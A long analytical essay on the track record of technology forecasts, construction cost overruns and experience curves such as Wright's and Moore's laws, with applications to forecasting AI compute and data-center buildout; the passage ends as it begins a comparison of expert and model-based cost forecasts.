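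But one of Hall's own examples counts against the energy theory. Hall calculates that a jetliner flying from Los Angeles to Sydney uses as much energy as it would take to put the plane into orbit, which would cut the trip to under an hour. If so, airlines already use enough energy for the faster trip but lack a safe and affordable vehicle to make it. *J. Storrs Hall is impatient* suggests that building one is technically harder than Hall allows.

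Nearly all the evidence about technologies that need little energy comes from computing. *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a sympathetic review from The Roots of Progress, calls computing the only technological revolution of the last 50 years that needed no more power than 1970s technology could supply. With only one big success, we can't separate the effect of low energy use from the effects of everything else that is special about computers.

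### The same writers, scored by somebody else

The consultancy Arb Research has scored the same three writers more systematically. Karnofsky, who helped run the funder Open Philanthropy at the time, asked Arb to collect predictions from the writers' essays, books and interviews (Karnofsky 2022, *The track record of futurists seems fine*). Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and ignored their fiction. Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) describes their record as not great but not terrible.

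Arb's published scoring spreadsheet for Clarke labels each prediction by theme, and some entries fit Hall's pattern well. Clarke expected ordinary passengers to fly at Mach 2 by 2019 and almost all freight to go by air eventually, and Arb marked both predictions wrong. Arb marked him right in predicting that students would submit their essays online and that computers would open up graphic design to amateurs.

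Medicine fits the pattern less well, because it generally needs little energy but predictions about it had mixed results. Doctors use computers for a second opinion, as Clarke's 1986 book about life in 2019 predicted, but nobody has the "antideath hormone therapy" it also described. Clarke expected surgeons to operate routinely on patients far away, which they rarely do.

One of the misses was about AI. The 1986 book said that engineers were working on "computers that program computers" and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb scored this as wrong for 2019, though it looks much better a few years later. Scoring at a fixed date counts a slightly late technology the same as an impossible one.

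### Computers against everything else

The best-known test of this kind uses forecasts that were not chosen for their energy use. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked which of them had happened.

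Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds separately rated every forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, and a 3 something that might still happen. The bottom two grades were for forecasts that were wrong or baffling. Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or better. The judges disagreed a lot about how many forecasts had come true, partly because some were as vague as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

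By this standard, about 45% of the 100 forecasts were accurate. Albright then divided them into nine fields, which Bell Labs' summary of the study lists as infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defense, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. Computers and communication scored about 80%, and no other field scored above 50%. If 15 of the forecasts were about computing, for example, 12 of those would have come true, compared with 33 of the other 85 (39%).

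In Albright's results, forecasts about computing did better than forecasts about any other field. The contrast between computing, which used little energy, and aerospace, which used a lot, fits Hall's view. But forecasts about health, biotechnology and lifestyle also did badly, and those fields don't need much energy either. If energy were the main cause, their forecasts should have done nearly as well as computing's.

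The individual forecasts support the same conclusion. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, one for days and the other for months, and a hibernating person would use less energy than one who is awake. The other two, about cheap missile defense and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, fit Hall's theory better. One of the four best-rated forecasts was about direct broadcasting from satellites to homes, which depends on rockets. A satellite needs a great deal of energy at launch but very little afterwards, so deciding which technologies count as energy-hungry takes some judgment.

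### Trends that last and trends that break

Albright explains the success of the computing forecasts differently. By 1967 computing and communications technology had been growing more capable and less expensive for years, so forecasters could extend both trends. They had no such record for human hibernation. Falling costs also kept the computing trends going by making it cheaper to experiment, so more people could contribute improvements, which lowered costs further.

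This seems largely right, but a visible trend isn't enough to make a forecast reliable. Energy use per person had been growing for nearly two centuries when it stopped. Aircraft had been getting faster for decades before airliners settled at just under the speed of sound around 1960. The planners behind the nuclear forecasts were also extending a well-established trend in electricity demand. In 2002 Albright knew which of the trends visible in 1967 had lasted, but Kahn and Wiener had to make their forecasts without knowing that.

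Although their explanations differ, Hall and Albright both find that predictions came true where an underlying trend continued. Hall adds that the trend in energy did not continue, which would hurt energy-hungry technologies without making them harder to predict in general. Someone forecasting flying cars in 1900, with 70 years of growing energy use ahead, would not have faced the same problem.

The computing forecasts may also have been easier to get right. Muehlhauser notes that we have no baseline, such as a 1967 poll of experts, for how surprising each forecast was at the time. One of the four best-rated forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers". Companies had already been buying computers for more than a decade, so this was a safer prediction than hibernation. Part of the gap between 80% and 39% could come from Kahn and Wiener making safer predictions about computing than about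 other fields.

### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

A forecaster who gave each item on a list a 45% chance and got 45% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much more confident than that. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing that it was very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

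This sentence has at least two readings. They may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them each had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which could mean a probability as low as 65%.

Muehlhauser prefers the more confident reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If all of the main 100 were more likely than these, each must have had a chance above 83%. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading, because even on the weaker one they should have got at least about 60 right.

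One possible defense is that the book also denies trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to cover only the book's broad scenarios, because the authors clearly attached likelihoods to the list of innovations, and his reading seems fair.

The forecasters were right about 80% of the time in computing, close to the confidence they had expressed, but half the time or less in every other field. If they had been suitably cautious about medicine and aerospace, their list would look respectable, so much of their mistake was treating all nine fields as equally predictable.

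### A larger sample with a different answer

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affect its accuracy. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

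This seems to contradict Albright, who found that accuracy varied greatly by field, but the two studies compared different sets of forecasts. Albright assessed Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, which all came from one book, used one method and looked 33 years ahead. Method and time horizon therefore couldn't explain why some did better than others, which left the subject as the main visible difference. Fye and colleagues compared forecasts that differed in method and horizon, which can hide a moderate effect of the subject. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that the effect is zero.

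Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why from their data. Albright's reason would fit this finding, since a long record of falling costs in a field lets forecasters use quantitative methods. The same advantage could then appear as an effect of the field in one study and of the method in another.

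The two studies also seem to disagree about the direction of errors, which matters more for an AI timeline, but only one of them could detect errors in both directions. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Kahn and Wiener expected too much by 2000, but an innovation on their list counts as a success whether it arrived in 1972 or 1999, so the scoring can't detect forecasts that were too cautious.

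Fye and colleagues' comparison may have the opposite weakness. We can measure an error in years only once the event has happened. If their comparison covers only events that have happened, it leaves out the technologies that never arrived, which are the worst cases of over-optimism. Long lists of exciting inventions are probably somewhat biased toward early dates, but we can't tell from these two studies by how many years.

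### Hydrogen and carbon capture

More recent evidence comes from companies' announcements of green hydrogen projects, which use a great deal of renewable electricity to make hydrogen by splitting water. Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects over three years. Developers finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity they had announced for 2023. Rising costs, a shortage of customers willing to pay, and uncertainty about subsidies and regulation contributed.

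Carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust for underground storage, also has a poor record. *What went wrong?* (Wang, Akimoto and Nemet, 2021) studied 263 projects from 1995 to 2018. Developers had cancelled or shelved 43% of them, including 78% of those designed to capture more than 300,000 tonnes a year. These figures don't include projects that were only delayed, so the share finished on time was probably lower than the share that survived.

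The 7% for hydrogen is far below the 45% that Albright found for Kahn and Wiener's list, but it is based on project announcements, which are closer to targets than to forecasts. A developer may announce a project partly to attract a subsidy. The 7% is mostly useful for judging how much to discount such announcements in a new industry with few customers.

These studies also don't isolate the effect of energy use, because none of them compares projects that need different amounts of energy but are similar in size, cost and dependence on subsidies. In the carbon-capture data, larger projects failed much more often, which suggests that size and cost contribute to failure. Solar power also needs a lot of hardware, yet official forecasters repeatedly underestimated how much of it would be built.

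### Which side is AI on?

In 1967 computing used little energy, its costs were falling and its trend was visible, so Kahn and Wiener's forecasts don't show which of these made it predictable. The three conditions no longer all hold for AI, because its data centers now use as much power as large cities.

If Albright's reason is right, higher energy use shouldn't matter much by itself. Electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost, and the computing power behind AI has followed its own steady trend. The energy needed for a computation also has more room to fall than the energy needed to move a person. Koomey writes in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that in 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman saw room for a hundred-billion-fold improvement in the electricity used per computation. By the time Koomey wrote, engineers had achieved less than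 a hundred-thousand-fold, which left at least a factor of a million. Airlines can't save energy on that scale because they still have to push a heavy object through the air.

AI fits the other half of Albright's explanation less well. Falling costs helped computing partly because they let more people experiment. Many people can now experiment with existing AI models, but developing a leading one takes data centers that few companies can afford. Some of the growth in computing power has also come from rising spending, and investors can stop that rise.

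The answer therefore depends on the forecast. A prediction about the cost of a computation resembles the computing forecasts of 1967, most of which came true. A prediction of how many gigawatts of data centers will be running in 2030 is more like the hydrogen announcements, because it depends on financing, construction and grid connections. A timeline for AI's abilities involves both kinds of prediction. The more those abilities depend on building extra data centers rather than on better chips and methods, the less reassuring Albright's 80% is.

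## Which construction projects run over budget, and by how much?

US utilities spent, on average, more than twice what they had estimated on every group of reactors they started between 1966 and 1977. The cause could be specific to reactors, or large projects of any kind could run over budget. Which explanation is right matters for AI because it depends on a lot of construction, most of it not nuclear. Two research groups have compared estimated and actual costs across many kinds of project.

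### Three large samples

For *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014) collected figures for 401 power plants and transmission lines in 57 countries, dating from 1936 to 2014. In *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, they report that the average project cost 66.3%, or $968 million, more than estimated. *Construction cost overruns and electricity infrastructure*, a third article on the same projects, reports that about three in four cost more than estimated and only 39 matched the estimate exactly.

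That average depends heavily on how many reactors the sample contains. In a British parliamentary debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a speaker said Sovacool had found an average overrun of 117% across 180 nuclear plants. If those 180 are among the 401 projects, the other 221 averaged about 25%.

In 2025 Sovacool and Ryu followed up with a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, this time including hydrogen plants and carbon capture. The average project went 40.6% over budget, Power Magazine reports, and took almost two years longer than planned, according to Boston University's *Investment Risk for Energy Infrastructure Construction Is Highest for Nuclear Power Plants*. But together the projects cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of 67%.

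The total is worse than the average because projects with big budgets tended to have bigger percentage overruns. The sample included power plants of little more than one megawatt, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). A solar farm of that size counts as much toward the average as a giant dam, but barely affects the total. The mix of projects had changed, so the fall in the average from 66% to 41% doesn't show that estimates improved.

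Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford management professor behind the study of 258 transport projects, has the largest collection of project data, which now covers more than 16,000 projects of 25 types in 136 countries. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, presents the results, and Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reprints long passages from it. Flyvbjerg compares the final cost with the estimate at the final decision to invest, excluding inflation. The average overrun is 62%, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, and only 8.5% of projects met both their budget and their schedule.

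The averages below come from the book, as reported in Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* reports the book's average for IT. The rail figure comes from the 58 rail projects in the earlier transport study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. A project is in the extreme tail if it goes at least 50% over budget. A tail is "fat" when very large overruns are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

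| Type of project | Average overrun | Extreme tail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | Fat: 55% of projects, averaging 204% over |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | Fat |
| IT | 73% | Fat: 18% of projects, averaging 447% over |
| Rail | 45% | Fat |
| Wind power | 13% | Not fat |
| Solar power | 1% | Not fat |

The two groups agree closely about nuclear power. Sovacool and Ryu's average overrun is 102.5%, according to CFO Brew's *Energy infrastructure is taking too long and is too expensive* (2025). The two groups' samples must share many reactors, though, because the world has only built several hundred. American reactors of the 1960s and 1970s overran by 207%, well above all of these nuclear averages.

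### Neither capital nor energy

Capital intensity does not explain the ranking in the table. Solar and wind farms need no fuel, so their owners pay for nearly everything before selling any electricity, yet solar has the smallest overrun in the table. IT projects, which often produce little more than software, have an average overrun of 73%.

The amount of energy a project handles doesn't explain the ranking either. A coal plant handles about as much energy as a reactor of the same output, yet Flyvbjerg's average overrun is only 16% for fossil-fuel plants and 8% for transmission lines.

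Size is a better candidate for explaining overruns. Day reports in Air Quality News that Sovacool and Ryu found a significantly higher risk of overruns above 1,561 megawatts. But few solar farms are that big, and most plants above the threshold are probably dams, nuclear stations or large fossil-fuel plants, so the threshold partly separates types of project rather than sizes. Within a single type, the evidence is mixed. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that in the 2014 sample, size mattered for dams but not for reactors. Flyvbjerg also finds fat-tailed overruns among small projects.

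Novelty explains less of the difference in overruns than one might expect. Dams are the oldest technology in the table, yet they run further over budget than solar farms, which are among the newest. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that forecasts costs from the record of past projects, found no significant difference in cost overruns between first-of-a-kind reactors and later ones. The first-of-a-kind reactors had smaller delays, but the cost comparison includes only seven of them and the delay comparison only five.

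Builders' own experience with a type of project may matter more than whether others have built one. Denmark gave its Great Belt rail tunnel to a Danish-led contractor, although Danes had little experience of boring tunnels, and the tunnel went 120% over budget. The engineer who ran the Hoover Dam project had spent years building dams with much the same team, and they finished early and under budget. However, Flyvbjerg chose these examples to make this point, and he would have had less reason to include an experienced team that failed.

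Long construction leaves more time for things to go wrong. In the 2025 sample, costs rose sharply among projects delayed by more than 87.5%. But a project that runs short of money also slows down, so the delays may not have caused the higher costs. Build time also doesn't explain the IT figures well, since few IT projects take nearly as long as an American reactor, which takes eight to eleven years.

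Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to custom design. Solar farms are modular: workers assemble them from many identical parts. A mistake in the first row of panels costs little, and the crew learns not to repeat it in later rows. A reactor produces nothing until it is complete, and its builders can't run half of it to see what needs changing. IT systems written for a single client have some of these problems too, which would explain why software can run further over budget than solar farms.

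Flyvbjerg doesn't seem to measure modularity separately from the results, which is a problem for this explanation. He counts coal and gas plants as modular because they consist of a few factory-made elements that boil water and turn a turbine, but that description could also fit a nuclear plant. It's easy to call something modular once we know it usually finishes on budget. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), Flyvbjerg and four coauthors only suggest custom design and hasty decisions as explanations.

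In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg et al. (2025) asked the managers of 219 projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. 28% answered seven or higher. They argue that this belief is mostly unfounded and harms projects. But managers' beliefs about uniqueness may have little to do with how much of a project's design is custom.

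Custom design still seems the best of these explanations, partly because it helps explain the others. People who build something only once can't practice, and they have to solve its problems during construction, which takes longer. But this is a judgment about a short list of project types, not a measured effect.

### When the average misleads

IT projects look fairly safe if we count only how many go over budget. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarizes the 2025 paper, which covers 5,360 IT projects. About 41% went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear projects.

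A minority of IT projects accounts for the average overrun. The 18% in the extreme tail averaged 447% over budget, which adds about 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects. That average is only 73%, so the other projects must have finished about 9% under budget on average. The same calculation for nuclear power leaves an average overrun of about 17% outside the tail, so reactors tend to go over budget even without an extreme overrun.

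An average overrun can be misleading because one extreme project can raise it sharply. Suppose ten projects each have a budget of $100 million. Four finish on budget, four go 10% over, one goes 40% over and one goes 420% over. The median overrun, or middle value, is 10%. The mean is 50%, and the project that went 420% over accounts for 42 of those 50 percentage points. If that project had gone 920% over instead, the mean would have doubled to 100% and the median would still be 10%.

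Real reactors show a milder version of this. For 128 pressurized-water reactors, the most common design, Oxford Global Projects gives a mean overrun of 95% and a median of 47%. A reasonable guess for one such reactor is therefore an overrun of about 50%, with a serious risk of a much larger one. But a country paying for a hundred of them should budget for the mean, because it will have to pay for the largest overruns too.

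For IT projects, even the mean overrun may be unreliable. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that overruns follow a power law. In the tail, the chance that a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is proportional to *x*^(−α), so a smaller α means a fatter tail. Percival reports that α is 0.92 for IT in the 2025 paper. Doubling *x* then divides the chance by 2^0.92, or about 1.9. Because this is less than 2, each doubling adds slightly more to the mean than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

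Such a distribution has an infinite mean, as does any with an α of 1 or less. The real mean for IT projects must be finite, because owners eventually give up or run out of money. But a few more extreme overruns in the next sample could change the 73% in the table considerably.

Cost overruns have fat tails partly because long projects are exposed to more shocks, such as recessions, elections and earthquakes. If a serious shock has a 5% chance of hitting in any year, a two-year project has about a 10% chance of being hit at least once, and a ten-year project has about a 40% chance. A late project also stays exposed for longer, so one delay can lead to another.

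Ordinary problems can also cause extreme overruns. When Flyvbjerg's team looked at high-speed rail projects with such overruns, they found problems that every project already lists among its risks. Two of the most common were archaeological finds, which digging in an old country usually turns up, and early delays in purchasing. Several of these problems together ruined projects that could probably have survived any one of them.

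### Optimism and salesmanship

Chance could explain why overruns vary, but not why estimates are so often too low. Flyvbjerg gives two main reasons, the first of which is honest optimism. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. In one study that Flyvbjerg cites, only 45% of people finished by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. People tend to imagine the work going well and to ignore how similar tasks turned out. Kahneman and some colleagues expected to write a textbook in two years, although one of them knew of no similar project that had taken less than seven, and they took eight.

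The second reason is strategic misrepresentation, in which the people behind a project deliberately give a low figure to get it approved. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote after retiring that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". Once the city has dug a big enough hole, he said, it has to find the money to fill it. Flyvbjerg thinks psychology dominates when little is at stake, and politics matters more as projects get bigger.

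Optimism and salesmanship both produce low estimates, so a low estimate alone doesn't show which one was responsible. Neither explains by itself why some types of project overrun more than others. Solar developers are presumably as optimistic as anyone else and also have investors to persuade, yet their average overrun is 1%. Politicians like to announce both new roads and new railways, but in the early transport study roads went 20% over budget and rail 45%. Optimism and salesmanship probably distort estimates most when nobody can easily check them. A bank can compare the price of a solar farm with hundreds of recent ones, but it has few recent reactors to compare with a new one.

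Overruns can also arise without bias in the estimates. If a government approves the projects that look cheapest, it will tend to choose the ones whose estimators happened to guess too low. The average approved project could then run over budget even if the estimates across all proposals were right on average.

These differences affect how much of the bias carries over into an AI timeline. An independent forecaster has no contract to win and so no motive to understate costs, but can still repeat companies' understatements by using their announced budgets and opening dates.

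### What counts as an overrun?

Construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that work like Flyvbjerg's exaggerates cost overruns. They objected to the choice of baseline, to counting scope changes as overruns and to generalizing from unrepresentative samples. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied with five rules for studying overruns, starting with a consistent definition, and accused the critics of breaking all five.

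The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. Suppose planners first suggest a railway at $100 million, the government approves it at $150 million, contractors sign for $180 million and the final bill is $200 million. The overrun is 100% measured from the first estimate, 33% from the approved budget and 11% from the contract. Flyvbjerg measures from the government's decision, and he says that using earlier baselines and including inflation would make some of his figures several times higher. Critics who measure from the signed contract get smaller figures. The budget the government approved is the right baseline for judging whether it knew what it was agreeing to. For an AI timeline, the right baseline is whatever figure the forecaster relied on, which may be an early announcement.

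The comparison isn't completely fair, even with the same baseline for every type of project. A solar developer may already have permits and a price for the panels when making the final decision to build. Utilities committed to many American reactors years before anyone had finished the design. Some of the gap between 120% and 1% could come from how much each industry knows when it decides. If so, the reactor estimates would be no more accurate, but more design work before the decision could reduce the overruns.

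*How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* treats changes of scope much as Flyvbjerg does. It counts any spending above the approved budget as an overrun, even though managers may object that the owner got a better building than the one originally approved. This is reasonable for whoever has to pay, but less useful for predicting AI, because a data center that costs 30% more after its owner added 30% more chips hasn't made compute any scarcer.

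The complaint about samples is harder to settle, since researchers can only use projects whose owners kept records and shared them. Flyvbjerg counts only finished projects, so in 2023 his database left out the long-delayed Vogtle reactors in Georgia, as Inside Climate News points out, which makes the nuclear average look better than it should. Well-known failures may also leave more public records than successful projects, which would make averages look worse than they should. Neither problem seems large enough to erase the gap in overruns between solar farms and reactors, but either could change the averages noticeably.

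### Data centers and chip factories

Flyvbjerg's list of project types includes neither data centers nor chip factories, and Sovacool's samples contain only energy projects, so applying these averages to AI requires choosing the most similar type. The IT category covers information systems, which are mainly software, so it is a weaker match for data centers than the name suggests. A data center is a large building full of factory-made equipment, much of it in identical rows, and in that respect it is more like a solar farm than a reactor.

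Epoch AI puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. Developers buy that hardware from manufacturers, so we can roughly estimate the overrun by assuming that its price stays as agreed and only the other $14 billion goes over budget. If that part went over by 16%, like a fossil-fuel plant, the whole project would cost about 5% more. If it went over by as much as the average nuclear plant, the whole project would cost about 38% more.

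Even the 38% overrun would set developers on a fixed budget back by less than six months if capacity kept doubling every year.

A chip factory is more worrying because it is a single huge project that has to work almost perfectly. If it went over budget or opened late, chips would be scarcer or more expensive for AI developers, and the $30 billion of hardware could cost more.

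## Which technologies get cheaper as more of them are built?

An overrun raises the cost of a project once, but a trend in unit costs can continue for decades. Suppose a data center's construction went as badly as a reactor's, so that the whole project cost 38% more than planned. If such projects were getting 10% cheaper every year, one built three years later would cost about what the first was supposed to. If they were getting more expensive, as reactors did in the United States and France, the later project would cost even more than the first.

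Some technologies that need a lot of hardware have become cheaper over time, and others have become more expensive. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of solar panels at about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The cost of US nuclear electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three over the decades they plot, although the two technologies came into use at about the same time.

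### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Researchers call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law, and write it as:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

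If *b* is 0.32, for example, the learning rate is 20%. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units and the latest one cost $100. The unit cost falls to $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000, $51 at 8,000 and $41 at 16,000. After ten doublings, at about a million units, it is $11. Each doubling requires as many new units as the factory has already made, so later savings take far more production than early ones.

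Small differences in the learning rate lead to large differences in cost over many doublings. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, imagine an energy technology growing from one megawatt to a million, which takes about 20 doublings. With a learning rate of 4%, the last megawatt costs 38 times as much as it would with a learning rate of 20%.

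Moore's law describes steady improvement over time instead. Gordon Moore's original prediction was about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers now use the name for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost in year *t* = (cost in year 0) × e^(−mt)

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast when cumulative output grows exponentially. If cumulative output is proportional to e^(gt), Wright's law makes the cost proportional to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with *m* = *bg*. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate that *b* is 0.38 and that cumulative output grew at a rate *g* of 0.318 a year. Their product, 0.121, closely matches the actual fall in prices of about 11% a year.

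Most successful products go through a long period of roughly exponential growth, and cumulative output grows even more steadily than yearly output because one bad year barely changes the total. If output grows by 10% a year on average, Lafond and colleagues' formula implies that the growth rate of cumulative output swings less than a quarter as much from year to year as the growth rate of yearly output. Cumulative output therefore rises so steadily over time that it is very hard to tell from past data whether production or time is responsible for the falling cost.

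When production slows down, the cost keeps falling at the same pace under Moore's law but falls more slowly under Wright's law. A slowdown in data-center construction could therefore leave AI developers with less computing power now and delay cheaper chips.

Causation in Wright's law may also run partly the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Learning rates can therefore be misleading. In Lafond and colleagues' data, milk production improved by 2% a year while cumulative output grew by less than 1%, which implies an absurd learning rate of 83%. Something other than accumulated experience must have caused most of that improvement.

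Even when a technology gets cheaper as more of it is built, the reason may be larger equipment and projects. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* separates the effects of learning and scale in power generation, and attributes a substantial part of the cost decline in several technologies to economies of scale. Those savings run out as equipment approaches its maximum practical size, so an experience curve can then predict cost reductions that don't happen.

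### Testing the laws on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six laws of this kind on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). The records were 10 to 39 years long. They used hindcasting, which means picking a past year, fitting a law to the data from before that year, forecasting the later costs and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave thousands of forecasts.

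Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on each year's output, which represents economies of scale, was slightly less accurate at short range. A more complicated law combining Wright's and Moore's fitted past data well but forecast badly, because it had enough adjustable numbers to fit random variation in the data. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

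Nagy and colleagues' forecast for solar power illustrates how quickly the uncertainty grows. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error that would put it between 3 and 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The typical error therefore grew from a factor of two after 11 years to a factor of about five after 21.

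Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison for 51 technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's. Forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The test also favored Wright's law, because its forecasts used the actual figures for later output. A real forecaster has to guess future output as well, so the small difference in accuracy could easily disappear.

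Their estimates also show that a high learning rate doesn't guarantee a fast fall in cost. The percentages below come from the growth rates and exponents they report.

| Technology | Yearly growth in cumulative output | Learning rate | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Ammonia | 11% | 40% | 7% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 4% |
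| Primary aluminum | 10% | 13% | 2% |

Ammonia had nearly the same learning rate as transistors, but its cost fell far more slowly because its cumulative output took almost seven years to double. Cumulative output of transistors doubled about every 14 months.

### How the errors grow, and which way they lean

Farmer and Lafond looked more closely at the size of the errors. They assumed that each year's cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and that the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. Shocks therefore accumulate instead of cancelling out. A forecast made *τ* years ahead from *m* past yearly changes then has an expected squared error proportional to:

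τ + τ²/m

The expected squared error of a cost forecast is proportional to the sum of two terms. The first is the number of years ahead, which accounts for future shocks. The second is that number squared, divided by the number of past yearly changes in the data, which accounts for misjudging the trend. With five past changes, the sum is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error (the square root) is about three times as large at 20 years. With 33 years of data, which Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels, the 100 falls to about 32.

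The formula was tested with about 6,400 hindcasts of up to 20 years on 53 technologies. The squared errors were roughly twice as large as it predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After the formula was adjusted for these runs, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at almost every horizon.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than the trend had implied, although they had fewer technologies to test. Extending a cost trend for 15 or 20 years therefore seems a little too optimistic, but far less so than estimates of reactor costs, which were off by a factor of three.

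Faster improvement also came with more uncertainty. A technology whose cost fell 10% a year typically had yearly shocks of about 10%, while one whose cost fell 50% a year had shocks of about 40%. Forecasters should therefore expect larger errors for the cost of computing than for the price of a plastic, even if both trends continue.

These encouraging results exclude nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond ranked 66 technologies by how strong the evidence was that they were getting cheaper, and nuclear electricity came last. They left it out of the forecast tests, along with 12 other technologies that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, gasoline, corn and cane sugar.

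### Solar power and the opposite mistake

Official and academic forecasters repeatedly expected solar power to cost more than it did. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections by nine teams whose models inform international climate policy. On average, the teams projected that solar investment costs would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

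At the average projected rate of 2.6% a year, solar costs would fall 23% in ten years, compared with 80% at the actual rate of 15%. The average projection for the tenth year was therefore nearly four times too high. Cost estimates for American reactors were too low by a similar factor, although reactors and solar farms are both capital-intensive.

Part of the reason is that many modelers set a minimum cost for solar power or a maximum speed at which it could spread. They needed some limit because a model that applies Wright's law with perfect foresight may project implausibly fast construction of solar panels. But actual costs repeatedly fell below the minimums, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supported those minimums. A forecast made in 2010 by simply applying Wright's law was much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the official or academic projections.

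Many of these projections were scenarios rather than predictions, so a team can't be faulted just because its scenario didn't happen. But that doesn't explain why all 2,905 were wrong in the same direction.

These models and the International Energy Agency also underestimated how much solar power the world would build, but extending the past trend was a poor guide to capacity too. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond pointed out that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. An optimistic scenario from the agency had solar panels generating 16% of electricity, which is only part of the world's energy use, by 2050. The agency's figure now looks too low, but solar still supplies only a few percent of all energy. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. This matters for AI because a forecast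 of how much computing power will exist is a forecast of production.

### Experts against simple curves

Hindcasts measure a formula's accuracy but don't compare it with that of experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison for six energy technologies. The study took probability ranges that experts had given in earlier years, produced equivalent ranges from Wright's and Moore's laws, and checked both against actual 2019 costs.

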